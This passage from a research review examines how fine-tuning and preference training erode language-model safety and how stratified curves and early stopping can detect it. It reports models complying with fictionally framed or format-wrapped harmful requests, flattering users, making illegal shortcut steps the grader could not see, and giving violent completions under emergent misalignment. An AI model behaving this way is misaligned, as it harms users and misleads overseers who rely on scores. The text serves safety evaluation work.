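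Eight attempts is a small sample, so regression to the mean probably affected these curves. It would have made the low group appear to rise, because some of its problems had scored low at first only by chance. The group stayed nearly flat anyway, so regression to the mean can't explain the stall, although it may have hidden some of the high group's progress. Because these are training curves, they are weak evidence about new problems. In a run of this kind on all 175 problems, accuracy on 32 LeetCode problems published after the team had collected its training data fell from 57.8% to 29.6%.

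Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the model's performance on the hard problems. They first trained it on about 9,000 problems of mixed difficulty, with eight attempts at each. Next, they trained it on the 72 hardest of the 175 problems, then on 50 of those, and finally on 25, with at least 64 attempts at each. The table gives accuracy on two held-out sets.

| Held-out set | Before reinforcement learning | After mixed training | After training on hard problems |
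|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, 166 problems | 60.2% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| Codeforces, 33 harder problems | 11.5% | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Mixed training helped slightly on the easier set and not at all on the harder one, which improved only after training on hard problems. This fits the idea that hard problems need many attempts. But a gain of seven points on 33 problems is only about two more problems solved. The last stage also allowed longer answers than the one before it, which may explain some of the improvement between the two stages.

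Decugis and colleagues found that their model improved more slowly on hard tasks than on easier ones, but still improved on both. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 4,522 software-engineering tasks and plotted the distribution of solve rates on the training tasks, with eight attempts at each. Under the plain weighting, the main change was that the model came to solve tasks with middling solve rates most of the time. Weightings that favour hard tasks shifted more of the improvement to those tasks. The plot includes every task at each stage, so no group was selected for its low score. Regression to the mean would also have narrowed the gap between easy and hard tasks, but the fitted stretch factor of 1.23 means that the gap widened.

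The pattern also appeared on held-out tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts was roughly proportional to k⁻ᵇ. A larger b means extra attempts help more, which happens when fewer tasks have solve rates near zero. Training with the plain weighting lowered b from 0.39 to 0.34. Ten times as many attempts would have cut the unsolved share by 59% before training and by 54% afterwards. A weighting that peaks at a solve rate of one third kept b at 0.39.

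Models can still improve on hard problems under the plain weighting. On 454 held-out coding problems, this weighting raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 15.2% to 37.4%, and the share of problems solved within 100 attempts from 52.2% to 62.5%. The team's own method, FADE, which gives most weight to problems near the model's current average solve rate, reached 40.7% and 68.2%.

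### Hard problems that improve late

Researchers can avoid selection artefacts by building difficulty into the problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, did this with an artificial language in which each symbol can expand into certain strings. A small model, trained from scratch, had to reduce a long string to the symbol it came from, using at most 256 tokens. At Level 1 the ordinary step-by-step solution fits within the limit. At Level 2 it is one step too long, and each further level adds another step. The model trained on Levels 1 to 3, and the team plotted its progress on held-out problems at Levels 1 to 5, averaged over three runs.

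The starting model could solve very few of the harder problems. With 1,024 attempts at each, it solved ten of 16 at Level 1, three at Level 2, one at Level 3 and none at Levels 4 and 5. Starting from this model, the team compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The curves show the share of problems solved within 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning led early in training but then levelled off. GRPO improved more slowly but overtook it and was still climbing at the end of training, with its largest lead on the hardest problems.

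GRPO pulled ahead because the model learned shortcuts. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", reducing "bae" to "a" takes two ordinary steps, but a model that has learned the combination can do it in one. These shortcuts became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered ordinary steps by about iteration 12,500. They made solutions short enough to fit within the limit at the harder levels.

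Some of the model's shortcuts broke the rules. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so an attempt with an illegal step could still count as a success. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including any illegal steps. GRPO also used the failed attempts and discouraged steps that were more common in failures than in successes on the same problem. As a result, the model trained with rejection fine-tuning made many more illegal steps than the one trained with GRPO. The team could see this only by checking every step, because the score counted legal and illegal solutions alike.

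The team repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 held-out circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. The starting model rarely solved any of these even with 1,024 attempts. These scores come from the end of training, so they show that performance on hard circuits improved, but not when it improved.

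### Leaving hard problems out of training

If hard problems teach the model little, a team might save time by leaving them out. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on either all five official difficulty levels of MATH or only Levels 1 to 3, then tested them on held-out problems. Training on only the easier levels gave higher overall accuracy for the smallest model (21.5% versus 18.7%) and the middle one (38.4% versus 36.6%), and almost the same accuracy for the largest. The official levels don't depend on the models' answers, so regression to the mean doesn't affect the comparison. The study reports held-out scores by level only at the end of training.

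The easier training set seemed to help even on Level 4 problems, which it did not contain. But the Level 4 scores are averages over four subjects, and the benefit is less consistent in the scores for each subject.

| Level 4 accuracy | 1.5B, all levels | 1.5B, Levels 1–3 | 3B, all levels | 3B, Levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 44.9% | 45.9% | 51.6% | 63.6% |
| Counting and probability | 20.7% | 25.2% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
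| Geometry | 12.0% | 23.2% | 27.2% | 23.2% |
| Number theory | 21.8% | 21.8% | 34.5% | 33.1% |
| Average of the four | 24.9% | 29.0% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the gain came from geometry. For the 3-billion-parameter model, algebra improved by 12 points while the other three subjects got slightly worse, so this result is poor evidence that easy training data helps with hard problems in general. A single curve for Level 4 would have hidden these differences between subjects, which is a reason to look at topics within a difficulty level when there are enough prompts.

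Yadav and colleagues attribute the results to a limit on what small models can learn. They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random sample of all five levels, the same size as the easier set. It did worse than the model trained on the full dataset, so the easier set's advantage can't come from its smaller size. But the model had only four attempts at each problem during training. If it solved a problem 5% of the time, all four attempts would fail 81% of the time, and the only signal would be small rewards and penalties for things like format and length. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a limit on the model's ability from a shortage of attempts.

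Some failures on hard problems may not reflect a lack of mathematical skill. At Level 5, the grader could not find a final answer in 18.1% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses, and the team noted that models sometimes reached the length limit before giving one. A stratified plot should show the share of these responses separately, because a longer limit might fix the problem.

### Forgetting easy problems

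Training mostly on hard problems can make a model worse at easy ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, first showed this with a small image classifier. They pretrained it on common and rare handwritten digits, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mostly rare ones. The share of held-out images that the model classified correctly at least once in several attempts rose and then fell, as its loss on the common digits steadily increased. The experimenters set the frequency of each digit, so the easy and hard groups were not selected by score.

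For mathematics, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, measured its accuracy on the training problems, discarded those it never solved and sorted the rest into difficulty groups by accuracy. They then trained a separate copy of the original model on each group. The copies trained on hard problems made little progress even on those problems.

This result is partly circular. The "hard" group contains only problems the model still rarely solved after training, so it excludes those that were hard at first but that the model learned. Sorting by final scores also reverses the usual effect of regression to the mean. Problems with unlucky final scores are more likely to be labeled hard, so a comparison using those scores would understate the hard group's gains. The team sampled 64 answers per problem, so luck probably matters less than the exclusion of learned problems. Sorting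 by the starting model's accuracy would have been a fairer test of whether the model can learn hard problems.

Training on hard problems looks better in the held-out results. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 128 attempts. The team also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
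| Qwen, all problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen, hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama, before training | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama, all problems | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, hard problems | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

Training on hard problems did better than training on all problems every time, but it beat the original model in only three of the six comparisons, by about one point at most. The gain of 0.2 points on MATH-500 amounts to one problem, and Llama got worse on two of the three benchmarks. The team trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

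When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-problem training from 512 to 2,048 steps, Qwen solved fewer problems overall within 128 attempts, and its average accuracy on MATH-500 fell. But among problems the original model had never solved, the share Qwen could solve within 128 attempts rose steadily. The combined score therefore hid both the progress on these problems and the forgetting of problems the model could already solve.

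Regression to the mean probably inflates the progress on unsolved problems. If the original model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts, which would make the problem look impossible. In 128 new attempts, the same model would have a 47% chance of solving it at least once without any training. This effect would add a similar false gain at every checkpoint and for every training method, so it can't explain why the curve kept rising or why training on hard problems beat training on all problems. It also can't explain the fall in average accuracy on MATH-500, since that score includes every problem.

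### Telling a late start from a permanent stall

A problem's starting solve rate gives a team only limited help in deciding whether to keep training when a curve is flat. Zhu and colleagues trained their model on four problems for 60 steps. Two that began with solve rates of 15.6% and 22% rose to about 80%. One that began at 12% reached only 36.7%, and another stayed at 12.5%. Four problems are too few for a general rule, but they show that problems with similar starting rates can behave differently.

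Sampling many answers from the starting model doesn't reliably show which problems it can learn to solve either. In the artificial language, the model found no solutions at Levels 4 and 5 in 1,024 attempts per problem, yet GRPO later made such problems solvable within 16. Success depended on how the model had learned the basic steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained several models, varying how often reduction steps appeared in the data and how often they came one after another. Models that had seen few long runs of reductions seldom developed the useful shortcuts, even when reductions were as common in their data as in the data of a model that did. A low starting score may therefore not show whether a model has useful partial skills.

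Plotting success within several attempts can reveal a late improvement sooner than plotting single-attempt accuracy. If single-attempt accuracy on a hard problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 1.6% to 14.9%. A team could also plot the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 to see a rare failure becoming more common. This requires 16 times as many answers per prompt, which may be practical for a few important strata.

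If the curve is still flat, the team can try more attempts per problem, which sped up learning when Zhu and colleagues trained on a single hard problem. Training on related problems may also help. On one of their four problems, the model improved faster when it trained on all four than when it trained on that problem alone. If neither change helps, the team has more reason to conclude that the problem is beyond the model's ability or that the checker is faulty.

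### How far the results apply to alignment

The preference-training results are the closest to alignment fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' DPO dataset includes harmlessness comparisons, but they grouped the pairs by the starting model's ranking, not by subject. UltraFeedback is mostly about general helpfulness. These studies make it reasonable to expect DPO to leave many wrong rankings in place, but they don't show whether it does so more often for dangerous requests.

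The reinforcement learning result most likely to carry over to safety training is that the model needs some successes to reward. But acceptable answers are often easier to find in safety training than in mathematics, because a model can refuse in one sentence. In the SFT runs by Zbib and colleagues, refusals of harmful prompts reached their ceiling within a few steps. A long stall seems more likely when a good answer takes skill, such as giving useful and safe advice on a dual-use question.

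Late improvement is harder to interpret in alignment training. A model might slowly learn to handle ambiguous requests better by combining several skills, much as the model in the artificial language combined steps. Or it might learn late in training to satisfy a grader without behaving well. Either would raise the score, so people would need to read answers from the hard stratum even when its curve looks good.

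Forgetting may be the most important result for safety. If a team trains mainly on subtle attacks, the model may get little practice on blunt requests, which most models already refuse. It could then get worse at refusing them, as Nguyen and colleagues' model got worse at easy mathematics. None of these experiments tests this, but a separate held-out curve for blunt requests would show whether it happens.

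## Training experiments: safety behaviour by harm category and type of request

Fine-tuning on ordinary data, such as everyday instructions, coding exercises and preference pairs, can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. The effect is not limited to the harmful material that can cause emergent misalignment. Its size depends on the training data, the test requests and what the grader counts as harm. Most of the results below compare benchmarks that each mix many harm categories, so they are better evidence about types of request, such as plain or disguised ones, than about categories such as fraud or self-harm.

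### Benchmarks that disagree about the same model

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure safety on models that have been trained well enough to do a real task. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using four settings for each, and tested every model after each of five passes through the data. The test had 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources, and Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, graded the answers.

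After training on GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave far fewer harmful answers than its starting version on SORRY-Bench, but more on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts that GPT-4o had classed as clearly harmful. A team using only one of these benchmarks could conclude that mathematics training had made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which benchmark it used. The two sets differ in wording as well as topic, so the disagreement doesn't show that any particular harm category got worse. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts across 44 categories, or about ten per category, which is too few to plot a useful curve for each.

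These curves show that harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and less common after that, which a before-and-after comparison would miss. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended with rates close to where they started, while the smallest model ended with a higher one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, compared three models before and after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely. The results after fine-tuning are averages over three random samples.

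| Model and training data | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 11.3 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| after Alpaca | 25.0 | 15.0 | 6.6 |
| after Dolly | 55.3 | 39.3 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 13.3 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| after Alpaca | 22.5 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| after Dolly | 54.0 | 51.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 9.3 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| after Alpaca | 27.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| after Dolly | 50.5 | 36.0 | 32.4 |

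Scores on all three benchmarks moved in the same direction in five of the six comparisons, but by very different amounts. HEx-PHI changed least every time. In the sixth comparison, Llama 3 fine-tuned on Alpaca, it fell by two points, which could be chance, while DirectHarm4 rose by 14. DirectHarm4 had the largest rise in four of the six comparisons. It covers only malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, which its designers chose because fine-tuned models did especially badly on them. The larger rises are some evidence that safety behaviour is more fragile on these topics than on others, but the benchmark combines all four into one score, so a rise could come mostly from one of them.

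### Incoherent answers and harmless compliance

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer at all, and a grader may wrongly label the resulting answers as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on ARC, a set of school science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the models then answered safety prompts with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

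The error may sometimes make a model look better. The smaller Qwen model's rate fell to 5.2% after training on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. If the model mostly answered the safety prompts with just "True" or "False", this apparent improvement is no more informative than the rise after ARC.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns a text low probability, as it does with most incoherent text. It is simpler to give incoherent answers their own label and plot their share as a separate curve for each stratum. A sudden jump in that share would be a reason to distrust the harm curve at the same checkpoint.

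Even in coherent models, compliance rates differed from rates of harmful answers. On checkpoints trained on Alpaca, a grader that checked for compliance gave higher rates than Llama Guard, which checked for harm. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful answers became rarer between the first and fifth training passes while compliance became more common. A small model may try to help and fail, so rising compliance does not always mean rising danger.

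### Which training data weaken refusal

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest comparison of training data, covering 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The researchers trained most of them for 200 steps on 1,600 examples, with three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured harmful compliance, the share of 288 held-out harmful requests that the model helped with. Their graders had a separate label for incoherent text, so one-letter answers should not have inflated the compliance rate.

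Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 models. Training on instructions raised it much more than training on narrow tasks. Among the seven main models, Alpaca caused a rise of at least 10 points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, in 15. GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points.

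A single run is weak evidence about a dataset, because three runs that differed only in their random seed had compliance rates up to 26 points apart. The training method also matters. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after instruction training that updated only a small set of added parameters, and with 54% to 84% after instruction training that updated the whole model.

Training length may partly explain why Cao and colleagues' results differ from those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who found little lasting damage in models of similar size. Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples, about an eighth of one pass through the Alpaca set used in the other study, so their models may have been in the early phase when refusal is weakest. The two teams also used different prompts and graders, so only a longer run with frequent checkpoints could settle this.

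Even with the same examples, the weight on each part of an answer can make a difference. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, point out that SFT weights every token equally. In their legal dataset, citations therefore took up 81% of the total weight and the answers to be learned only 5%. Their method sorts tokens into groups and gives a group with n tokens a share of the weight equal to

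nᵅ / (sum of nᵅ over all groups).

Ordinary SFT is α = 1, and α = 0 gives every group the same share. With citations at 81%, answers at 5% and the remaining prose at 14%, setting α = 0.5 would raise the answers' share to about 15%. Heimann and Jacob found that as they shifted the weights, the amount by which fine-tuning weakened the model's safety guardrails changed steadily, even at matched task accuracy. Two runs with the same data and task score can therefore differ in safety, and a held-out task curve would not show the difference.

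Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safety much more than others. Li and colleagues scored each example by whether the model's internal representation of it was closer to harmful answers or to refusals. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples closest to harmful answers raised its unsafe rate on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% for random examples. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 closest to refusals lowered it to zero. Both sets came from the extremes of the ranking, and zero unsafe answers could also mean that the model refused too much.

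### Models that recognise harm and still comply

Cao and colleagues tested whether models stop refusing because they no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on each original chat model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.8% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

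The change appeared slightly later, at the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the answer. The team measured the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests at this position. Models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original gap, compared with 87% for the others. The scores for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which had stayed the same. Across all 138 models, those with larger increases in harmful compliance tended to keep less of the gap (rank correlation −0.87).

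Some change at this position is normal because the model computes the first word of its answer there. A probe for request length also got worse after fine-tuning, but it tracked refusal much less closely. The result still doesn't prove that the drift causes compliance, since a probe can only show what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

Within one model, the internal representations of the requests it complied with had moved furthest. A pooled refusal rate therefore combines requests whose representations have hardly moved with others that the model now treats much more like harmless ones. Cao and colleagues also followed one run for each combination of model and dataset. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation had dropped to 50% after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final value of 45%. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 points, out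 of an eventual rise of 22.

### Olmo 3: preference training raises both kinds of compliance

Preference training can weaken refusal even when it is meant to make a model behave better. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, whose developer, Ai2, has published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, compared models before and after DPO. They used published SFT checkpoints for three of the four models below and trained the DPO versions themselves. They trained the Olmo models and Llama on Dolci, Olmo 3's set of about 260,000 preference pairs, and Tülu on its own set.

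| Model | Harmful responses, SFT → DPO | Benign requests answered, SFT → DPO | General accuracy, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% → 13.2% | 89.6% → 98.0% | 54.1% → 62.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 100% | 58.8% → 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% → 21.7% | 88.8% → 98.8% | 40.4% → 43.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88.4% → 97.6% | 50.7% → 62.3% |

All four models became more accurate, answered more benign requests and gave more harmful responses, as if DPO had made them more compliant in general. Averaging the share of benign requests answered with the share of harmful requests that drew no harmful response would hide the loss of safety in three of the models, because their averages would rise by two to four points. Tülu's average would fall, but by less than two points, so its loss of safety would look minor.

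The increase for the smaller Olmo model is only 1.2 points, but other evidence, including Latif and colleagues' results, supports the same conclusion. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that the model's safety-relevant values grew stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO, although a tendency to refuse can distort such measurements. The best amount of preference training may depend on the purpose. Ettinger and colleagues found that performance peaked at different amounts of preference data in different task domains, and chose their dataset size as a compromise.

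How a harmful request is presented also matters. In its September 2026 account of the case, Ai2 gives the example of requests for dangerous instructions framed as a story or hypothetical scenario. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt about a thriller in which a character illegally converts a pistol to fire automatically. The SFT checkpoint refused, but the model trained with ordinary DPO tried to comply. The average rates in the table combine plain requests with requests disguised in several ways, so they can't show how much of the rise came from fictional framing.

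Adding a formatting instruction can have a similar effect. According to Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution*, after SFT the older OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but after DPO it complied with them. A held-out set could test for such changes by presenting the same harmful request plainly, as fiction, as a hypothetical and with a formatting instruction. If the fiction curve rose while the plain one stayed flat, the topic could not explain the difference.

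### Tracing the change to preference pairs

Goodfire's predictive data debugging is a four-step method for finding, before training, the behaviours that a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken.

1. Run the preference pairs through the SFT model and use a sparse autoencoder to describe both answers. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts, such as refusal or religious texts.
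2. Combine features that tend to occur together, and group the pairs by the concepts in their answers, regardless of which answer is the preferred one.
3. In each group, measure how much more often a concept appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset. This removes general effects, such as preferred answers being longer.
4. Keep the patterns that have the same direction in both halves of the data, and read the pairs behind them.

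For Llama 3.1 8B, these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how concepts changed between the SFT and DPO models' answers. A second version, for effects specific to certain kinds of prompt, explained 58%. The team sampled the answers on prompts from Dolci itself, so neither figure is a held-out result.

The method found pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer, and the preferred answer complies.

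To test whether such pairs were responsible, Bhalla and colleagues scored how strongly each answer resembled a refusal inside the SFT model. They then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer was most refusal-like compared with the preferred one, and repeated DPO. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, harmful responses fell from 14.3% to 5.1%, while the share of benign requests answered fell from 100% to 97.6% and accuracy from 69.8% to 68.8%. This result is the most convincing because the team tried only one filter on that model. For the two smallest models, it tried several and reported the best, which may inflate the scores.

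All four filtered models answered more benign requests than their SFT checkpoints did, and none gave harmful responses more often, so filtering didn't just push the models back towards refusing everything. The experiment is good evidence that a small share of the pairs caused much of the damage. It doesn't isolate the effect of the fictional pairs, because the filter selected pairs by refusal, not by framing.

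A second remedy, reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes the DPO loss to

−log σ( M + λ·(r₊ − r₋) ),

where M is the implicit reward margin, r₊ and r₋ measure how refusal-like the preferred and rejected answers are, and λ is negative. Take λ = −2 and a pair whose preferred answer complies (r₊ = −1) while the rejected one refuses (r₋ = 1). The added term is 4, so at M = 0 the pair's weight in training drops from 0.5 to 0.02. If the preferred answer is the refusal, the weight rises to 0.98.

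Reward shaping cut harmful responses to 1.4% for the smaller Olmo model, but that model answered only 80.4% of benign requests, compared with 89.6% after SFT and 98.0% after ordinary DPO. Llama and Tülu also answered fewer benign requests after reward shaping than after SFT, although reward shaping left fewer harmful responses than filtering did in all four models.

### Changes too narrow for a standard test

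A broad test can miss an increase in sycophancy. Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same on a suite of 15 sycophancy tasks before and after DPO on Dolci. But the prompt-specific analysis had found a group of muddled or pseudo-profound physics questions for which the preferred answers flattered the user. On 100 new prompts of this kind, a grader's rating of how much the model praised the user rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale.

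The same analysis predicted that the model would offer more links on sensitive topics. On 100 prompts asking for reliable sources, the number of broken links rose from 37 after SFT to 412 after DPO. A third group of pairs rewarded stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, and the model also became more willing to write those. Ai2 notes that few researchers would think to test for this in advance.

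These narrow changes were harder to reverse than the general loss of refusal. Removing 9,732 pairs whose preferred answers contained links only reduced the number of broken links to 354. The strongest reward shaping lowered the physics praise rating to 1.80, but this change was not statistically significant. Filtering out the fish stories made almost no difference. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the model also learns these habits from related examples elsewhere in the data. They found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT set.

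Even when a team can't fix such a behaviour, it can use the predictions to choose strata. If it finds a group of suspicious pairs before training, it could define a new stratum from that group, write new prompts for it and plot its curve from the first checkpoint. Many of these groups make up only about 0.1% of the dataset, so a random held-out set of 1,000 prompts would contain about one example of each.

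## Detection experiments: which signals give warning before harmful behaviour appears

A curve of harmful behaviour shows a problem only once it has begun. An earlier warning would let a team stop training before the damage, or at least test more closely at the right moment. Researchers have mainly looked for one in emergent misalignment, because they can produce it on demand with a known dataset. So far, the signals they have found are more useful for recognising harmful checkpoints than for predicting them.

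### Alarms, lead times and candidate signals

To test a warning signal, researchers choose a measure of harmful behaviour and a threshold for it, such as 6% of answers. An alarm flags a checkpoint when the signal passes a set level. The lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the step at which the harmful behaviour crosses its threshold. If the behaviour crosses its threshold at step 50, an alarm at step 30 has a lead time of 20 steps, and an alarm at step 60 has a lead time of −10.

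A missed detection is a harmful checkpoint that the alarm doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a flag on a harmless one. Researchers can also count these errors by run, which may give a different result. If the alarm starts flagging checkpoints 20 steps before harmful behaviour appears, the run counts as a success, but counting by checkpoint makes each of those early flags a false alarm.

Stratified curves suggest three alarms:

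- **A widening gap.** The difference between two strata, such as easy and hard prompts, grows well beyond its starting value.
- **A reversal.** One stratum falls clearly below its own earlier best while the average keeps rising.
- **A stall under falling loss.** One stratum's score stays flat over several checkpoints while held-out loss keeps falling.

Training runs do produce these patterns. Decugis and colleagues measured a widening gap in coding, Nguyen and colleagues saw models get worse at easy mathematics, and Chen and colleagues found rankings that barely changed while the loss fell. But these studies don't report how often the patterns would raise false alarms or miss harmful behaviour, and neither of the two 2026 monitoring studies described below tests the patterns.

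Each pattern also has a weakness as a warning sign. A gap widens whenever a model learns the easy prompts first, which is often harmless. A stall can come just before a sudden improvement, as in the multiplication experiment. A reversal in the stratum that measures the harm gives no lead time, because the harm has already appeared. To give warning, the reversal would have to appear first in another stratum, such as one with milder failures.

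### Emergent misalignment and the tests that miss it

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect.

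The usual safety tests can miss this change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. The insecure model scored lower on tests of general alignment (77.0% against 90.4%) and deception (26.9% against 50.0%). But it refused nearly as many of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak benchmark (98.1% against 99.0%). A held-out set of only harmful requests would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two models.

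The gap between the insecure and secure models also varied across harmless questions. The insecure model scored 32 points lower when asked what it would wish for, but the difference was only two points on a question from someone who has had enough of their husband. To catch emergent misalignment, a team therefore needs a stratum of open-ended, harmless questions, including some about what the model wants or would do with power.

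### Early stopping in 12 open models

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, usually with two random seeds each. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, saving checkpoints every few steps over about 40 steps. The test had 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about going after the person with a gun.

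The measure of harm is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. The subtraction removes any damage that fine-tuning on code does in general. The gap was statistically significant on both seeds for only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and on one seed for three more.

In these seven runs, the models mostly learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. For each run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint without a significant gap. By that checkpoint, the model had made an average of 93% of its eventual progress on held-out examples of the coding task. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. Stopping early would therefore have sacrificed little of that progress in most runs.

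The weak point is that a checkpoint counts as safe whenever the gap has a p-value of at least 0.05. A high p-value can mean that the gap is small or that the test was too imprecise to measure it. A gap of 1.34 points on one DeepSeek-V3.1-Base seed didn't count as harm, but a gap of 1.02 points for Qwen3-235B did. The table shows four results from the end of training, none of them significant. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published gaps and p-values.

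| Model (first seed) | Gap | p-value | Gaps consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | 0.205 | −0.7 to +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.99 | 0.051 | 0.0 to +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +0.22 | 0.287 | −0.2 to +0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | −0.28 | 0.274 | −0.8 to +0.2 |

The result for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is consistent with a gap as large as the 3.06 points measured for DeepSeek-V3.1, the most clearly misaligned model in the study. An interval this wide on a 0-to-10 scale implies that at least one of the two copies had at most about 50 scored completions out of 720. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that turned into code, which may be why so few were left.

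A better rule would be to call a checkpoint safe only if the upper end of the interval is below the largest gap the team will accept. With a limit of half a point, only the Qwen3-4B result in the table would pass. A small or noisy test makes it harder to call a checkpoint safe under this rule, but easier under the p-value rule.

The search also runs backwards from the end of training, so it can skip an earlier checkpoint that showed significant harm. A team can't identify the last safe checkpoint until it has trained past it. The team would have to wait for a significant gap and then return to that checkpoint, so the method limits the damage but gives no warning.

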